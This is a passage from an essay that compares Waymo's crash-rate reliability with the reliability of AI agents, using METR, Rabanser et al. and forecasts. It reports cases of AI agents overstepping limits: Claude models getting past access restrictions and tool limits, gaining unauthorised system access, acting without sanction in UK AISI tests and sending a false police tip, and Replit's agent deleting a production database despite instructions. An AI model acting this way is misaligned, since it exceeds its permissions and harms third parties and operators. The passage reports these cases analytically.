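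This criticism does not undermine her work on causes. She attributed nearly a third of the crashes to unexpected behaviour by other road users. In some of these, the driverless car had detected a vehicle backing out of a driveway but did not slow down or honk. The other driver may well be legally at fault in such a crash, but a good human driver in the same position as the driverless car would often have prevented it.

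### The record in nines

Waymo's advantage over human drivers can be expressed in nines, since each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds one nine, whatever the starting rate. The first row below uses the insurance institute's study, and the other rows use Waymo's figures to June 2026. The crash counts in those other rows were calculated from Waymo's rounded percentages. The ranges account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the benchmark.

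| Kind of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | Nines better than people | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 68% | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Any injury | about 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Airbag deployment | about 80 | 437 | 82% | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 58 | 95% | 1.3 | 0.8 to 2.0 |

These numbers are small, despite the impressive percentages. They are also differences from human drivers, who are already very reliable. If a failure means a serious crash, people driving on ordinary streets in these cities have about 6.7 nines of reliability per mile, and Waymo has about eight.

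The figure people quote most, the 95% reduction, is the least certain because it rests on three crashes. The long-run average over the same distance could be as low as 0.6 crashes or as high as 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. One more serious crash would lower the estimate to 93%, and one could still be added, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

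The trend in this figure is no more reliable. The figure was 92% in an earlier Waymo update, at about 170 million miles, and 94% in March 2026, when there had been roughly three serious crashes where 50 were expected. By June there were still about three, where 58 were expected. The last rise came from another 51 million miles without a serious crash. A stretch like that would happen about half the time even if the cars had not improved.

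### Why deaths need far more miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show how safe they are, measured by deaths. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, which divides three by the failure rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. To measure its death rate to within 20%, it would need about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on nearly 100 deaths. Waymo drives about four million miles a week, so covering 8.8 billion miles would take about 40 years at its present pace.

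Waymo has now almost reached the smaller distance, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. The company does not report fatal crashes separately because it says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Based on the data in Teoh and colleagues, Waymo appears to be near that threshold. Human drivers in the four cities were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's, partly because it counts every vehicle involved. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. No fatal crashes would be good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, but two would not.

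For now Waymo fills the gap with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set off the collision, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, although it depends on Waymo's own model of how the other driver would have reacted.

### What crash rates leave out

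Early in 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. The crash counts as one injury crash in the statistics, but its effect on the public may be much larger than that of others. Teoh and colleagues observe that single crashes were enough to end the driverless programmes of Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and of Cruise.

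Crash statistics also omit failures that don't cause a collision. Streetsblog NYC (2026) lists Waymo cars that passed school buses, blocked emergency vehicles and parked in bike lanes. The school-bus problem led to a Waymo recall, but it would not have appeared in a crash record unless a car had hit a child. Any reliability figure that counts only the worst outcomes as failures has the same weakness.

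The number of crashes in a city also depends on how far the fleet drives. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. A fleet that drives ten times as far must cut its crash rate by a factor of ten, which is another nine of reliability, to keep the number of crashes the same.

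The record also covers a limited set of roads. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and the published comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo now has some mileage. None of the five areas gets appreciable snow. Waymo already serves more than ten cities and is preparing to drive without a human in Denver, which does. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and adds that the present data would not be enough to track a large expansion.

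The crash figures also don't measure the software alone, because remote staff help cars that are stuck. Waymo says this help has always been part of the design and that an outside auditor has approved it. Cummings's objection to calling such cars self-driving doesn't change the crash rate, which is what other road users care about. But her objection matters to anyone who wants to know how many nines of reliability the software has by itself, or what happens when many cars need help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

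### Outcomes without effort

Waymo's record cannot show whether each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy claims, because the company publishes its failure rate but not how much work it took to lower it. Outside guesses at total spending, such as Kelly's $25 billion, are not broken down by year or purpose.

Even the failure rate is difficult to use, because it has changed little. Teoh and colleagues found that police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, a gain of about a sixth of a nine that could be due to chance. Subtracting Waymo's March 2026 totals from its June totals gives about 27 injury crashes in three months, compared with 161 expected at the benchmark rate. That is 83% fewer than expected, and the reduction for all earlier driving was 82%.

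Plotted against Waymo's spending, these figures would form a nearly flat line, but that wouldn't show that further nines had become unaffordable, because Waymo was also spending money on expansion. *From the road* (2026) describes Waymo adding airports, joining up its Bay Area territory and driving enough in Atlanta to report results there, all between one update and the next. Some unknown part of the work went into achieving the same number of nines in more places.

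## Whether the comparison holds for AI agents

Anyone who expects AI agents to take as long as driverless cars is assuming that an agent's mistakes are as serious as a car's, that agents become reliable just as slowly, that nobody can catch their mistakes in time, and that companies cannot deploy them any faster. Patel raised objections to several of these assumptions with Karpathy, and evidence from the following year bears on all of them.

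### What a mistake costs

Karpathy thinks a mistake in production software can be worse than a car crash, because in software it is "almost unbounded how terrible something could be". Patel added that an agent writes code much faster than a person does, so if it made one catastrophic mistake in the amount of code a programmer writes in seven years, the mistake would happen in far less than seven years.

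The incidents on record are mostly milder than that. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got past a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, was inventing and performing practice tasks on random web pages when it told a Philadelphia police site that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went into the site's spam and never reached the police. Anthropic told the police about it in October, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic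 AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the company for the delay. Counts of agent incidents are probably less complete than car crash records, because a crash is obvious at once and an agent's mistake can go unnoticed for months.

Other incidents were more serious. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems on four occasions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government test. These were cybersecurity tests run without the released models' safeguards, so they do not give a failure rate for ordinary use.

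The best evidence on ordinary use comes from simulated customer service. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and that severe violations were rare. The paper also cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Karpathy's premise therefore holds for the worst cases but not for the typical one. An agent that can delete a database needs many more nines of reliability than one that drafts emails, which can do useful work with one or two.

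### How fast reliability improves

Engineers spent years teaching cars to see and to cope with the unfamiliar, such as a person waving traffic down another road. Patel's strongest objection was that general models already have some of this ability, so using them in a new field should be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted how much developers were getting "for free", because the models were still fallible and had many gaps.

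Rabanser and colleagues tested whether newer models make more reliable agents. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had no known errors.

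The researchers kept reliability separate from accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose two agents are each 80% accurate. The first always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the remaining two, while the second completes each task four times out of five. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks not to give it. For a task with success rate *p*, the researchers score outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)², then average over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. An agent that always failed would also score 1, so the score is of little use without the accuracy.

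This is one of twelve metrics, which the researchers group under four headings.

| Heading | What the researchers did | What they found in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, steps and costs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but many still stumbled over rewording |
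| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were and compared the answers with the results | Better calibration, but no clear gain on GAIA in telling successes from failures |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Fewer violations |

The overall score, which excludes safety, rose only slightly in 24 months, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The better calibration is evidence against Cummings's claim that language models cannot assess their own estimates, although agents that correctly state their average success rate may still be unable to identify which tasks they failed.

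However, the score does not measure nines, because nines depend on accuracy, which Rabanser and colleagues set aside. Their robustness metrics divide accuracy under disturbance by normal accuracy. An agent whose accuracy is 50% normally and 45% under disturbance scores 0.9. A newer agent with accuracies of 90% and 81% also scores 0.9, although its failure rate under disturbance is 19% rather than 55%. Agents can therefore gain nines while the score stays nearly flat, which means only that their remaining failures are still about as erratic as before.

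*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 544 simpler prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average was 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

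Much of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will give four right answers in a row only 89% of the time if its errors are independent. The test also overstates how often models fail on easy questions, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. Patel thought perception was one of the things developers were getting without extra work, so his argument is stronger for agents that work with text and code than for those that must read a screen or a photograph.

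METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was only about 25 minutes. METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. Extending that line gives horizons of roughly nine minutes at 90% success and 30 seconds at 99%.

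*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If the model succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks, and the curve relating success to task length has kept its shape, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of eight or nine minutes.

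On the same assumptions, and with a doubling time of 3.6 to four months, the failure rate on tasks of a given length would fall from 10% to 1% in about 15 to 17 months. That is somewhat faster than the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy's figures imply for Tesla. Each later nine would take nearly the same time as the one before.

The estimate is rough, because METR has not measured the 99% horizon. Doing so would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. METR expects the 99% trend to be similar to the trends at 50% and 80%, because those two are similar to each other. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to include uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor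 of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI does not rise in a straight line with task length, since two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for it. If so, splitting a half-hour task into short pieces may gain little reliability, because each piece is nearly as likely to fail as the whole.

### Catching mistakes before they matter

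A self-driving car that turns into oncoming traffic cannot retry the turn, but a person or a program can test much of an AI agent's work before it is used, and the agent can start over if the result is wrong.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, and a check catches 99% of its errors without rejecting any good work. In 1,000 attempts, the agent makes 100 errors and the check catches 99 of them, so 0.1% of attempts end in an undetected error. The agent alone has one nine of reliability, but the agent and the check together have three. A check that catches a share *c* of errors adds −log₁₀(1 − *c*) nines, however reliable the agent is. Developers can therefore gain nines by building a better check, without the long work of improving the agent.

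Mathematics has the best checks. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Without a checker, an author would need more than seven nines of reliability per line to have even odds of writing that many lines without an error. With the checker, Claude could make any number of mistakes along the way, because Lean does not accept a faulty step.

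Ordinary software has weaker checks, but they are often good enough. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, too many for the engineer to have read most of them closely, so confidence in the code has to come largely from tests. A rewrite suits this approach because the old program shows what the new one should do. Still, unlike a proof checker, which covers every step, tests cover only the cases that someone thought of.

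Many tasks have no good check. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, so some work that passes the tests is still not good enough. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Automatic checks also help developers train models, since a program can score millions of attempts and training can reward the right ones. Agents therefore tend to improve fastest on tasks where their mistakes are easiest to catch. When success is hard to define, it is harder both to train agents and to catch their mistakes.

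A check also has to come before the damage. Engineers can restore a deleted database if they have a backup, but nobody can unsend a false tip to the police. When a human reviewer does the checking, the agent remains an assistant. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own.

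Repeated attempts also have limits. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Even with a perfect way to check each attempt, most of the gain from trying again would come from the tasks where GPT-5 sometimes succeeded.

### When one success is enough

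Low reliability is enough for some tasks because they need only one success. A mathematician needs one valid proof, and an attacker needs one way into a network. If each try has a 10% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With a 1% chance per try, 300 tries give 95%. The same arithmetic is why high reliability takes so many trials to prove.

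In Kelly and colleagues' results, one model was consistently right on only 18.6% of the question families but could find the answers within four tries on more than 98% of them. It performs poorly by the standard we apply to drivers, but is almost as good as the leading models by the standard that matters to an attacker.

So the gap between demo and product doesn't protect against misuse. A company needs an agent to work nearly every time before trusting it with customers' money, but a criminal can ignore the same agent's failures as long as they use few resources and go unnoticed. The calculation assumes that tries are independent, and more tries won't help with a problem the model cannot solve at all. But defenders can't assume that a model that fails at a task will keep failing.

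### How fast agents can spread

A company must buy and maintain another car for each driverless taxi it adds. Patel pointed out that running another copy of a language model costs far less, and Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". He thought Waymo still had few cars because they did not pay for themselves, and suspected that its remote staff did more than passengers realised.

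He still expected agents to face some of the cars' other obstacles, including law, insurance and public opinion, and asked what would be "the equivalent of people putting a cone on a Waymo". In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could stop a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Some of the law is already taking shape. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia confirmed that companies are liable for what their chatbots tell customers, according to the American Bar Association's *Business Law Today*. That gives companies a reason to be careful about where they use agents, but it is far less demanding than the permits and years of road testing that driverless cars went through.

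Coding assistants are already widely used despite their imperfect reliability. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this wide use to the programmers who review the assistants' output. Companies could not rely on human review in the same way for driverless taxis, because putting a person in every car to watch the road would save no labour. Companies can therefore release agents with fewer nines of reliability and add the rest later. But a fault in an agent can reach many users before anyone finds it, whereas Waymo's slow expansion gave its engineers time to find problems in a small fleet.

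### How the forecasts have fared

Karpathy was reacting to people who predicted too much too soon, but since then most forecasters have predicted too little. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

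Patel has changed his mind as well. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published in November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. But mathematics has the strongest checks of any field, and one success is enough there, so progress in it is the weakest evidence about work that an agent must get right every time without a check.

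Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within months of the interview. In January 2026 he wrote on X that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand in November, and that by December agents were doing about 80% of it. In February he wrote that coding agents had basically only started working in December. He still found subtle conceptual errors in their code, often because an agent had made a wrong assumption and continued without checking it. He advised people to watch agents closely on any code they cared about.
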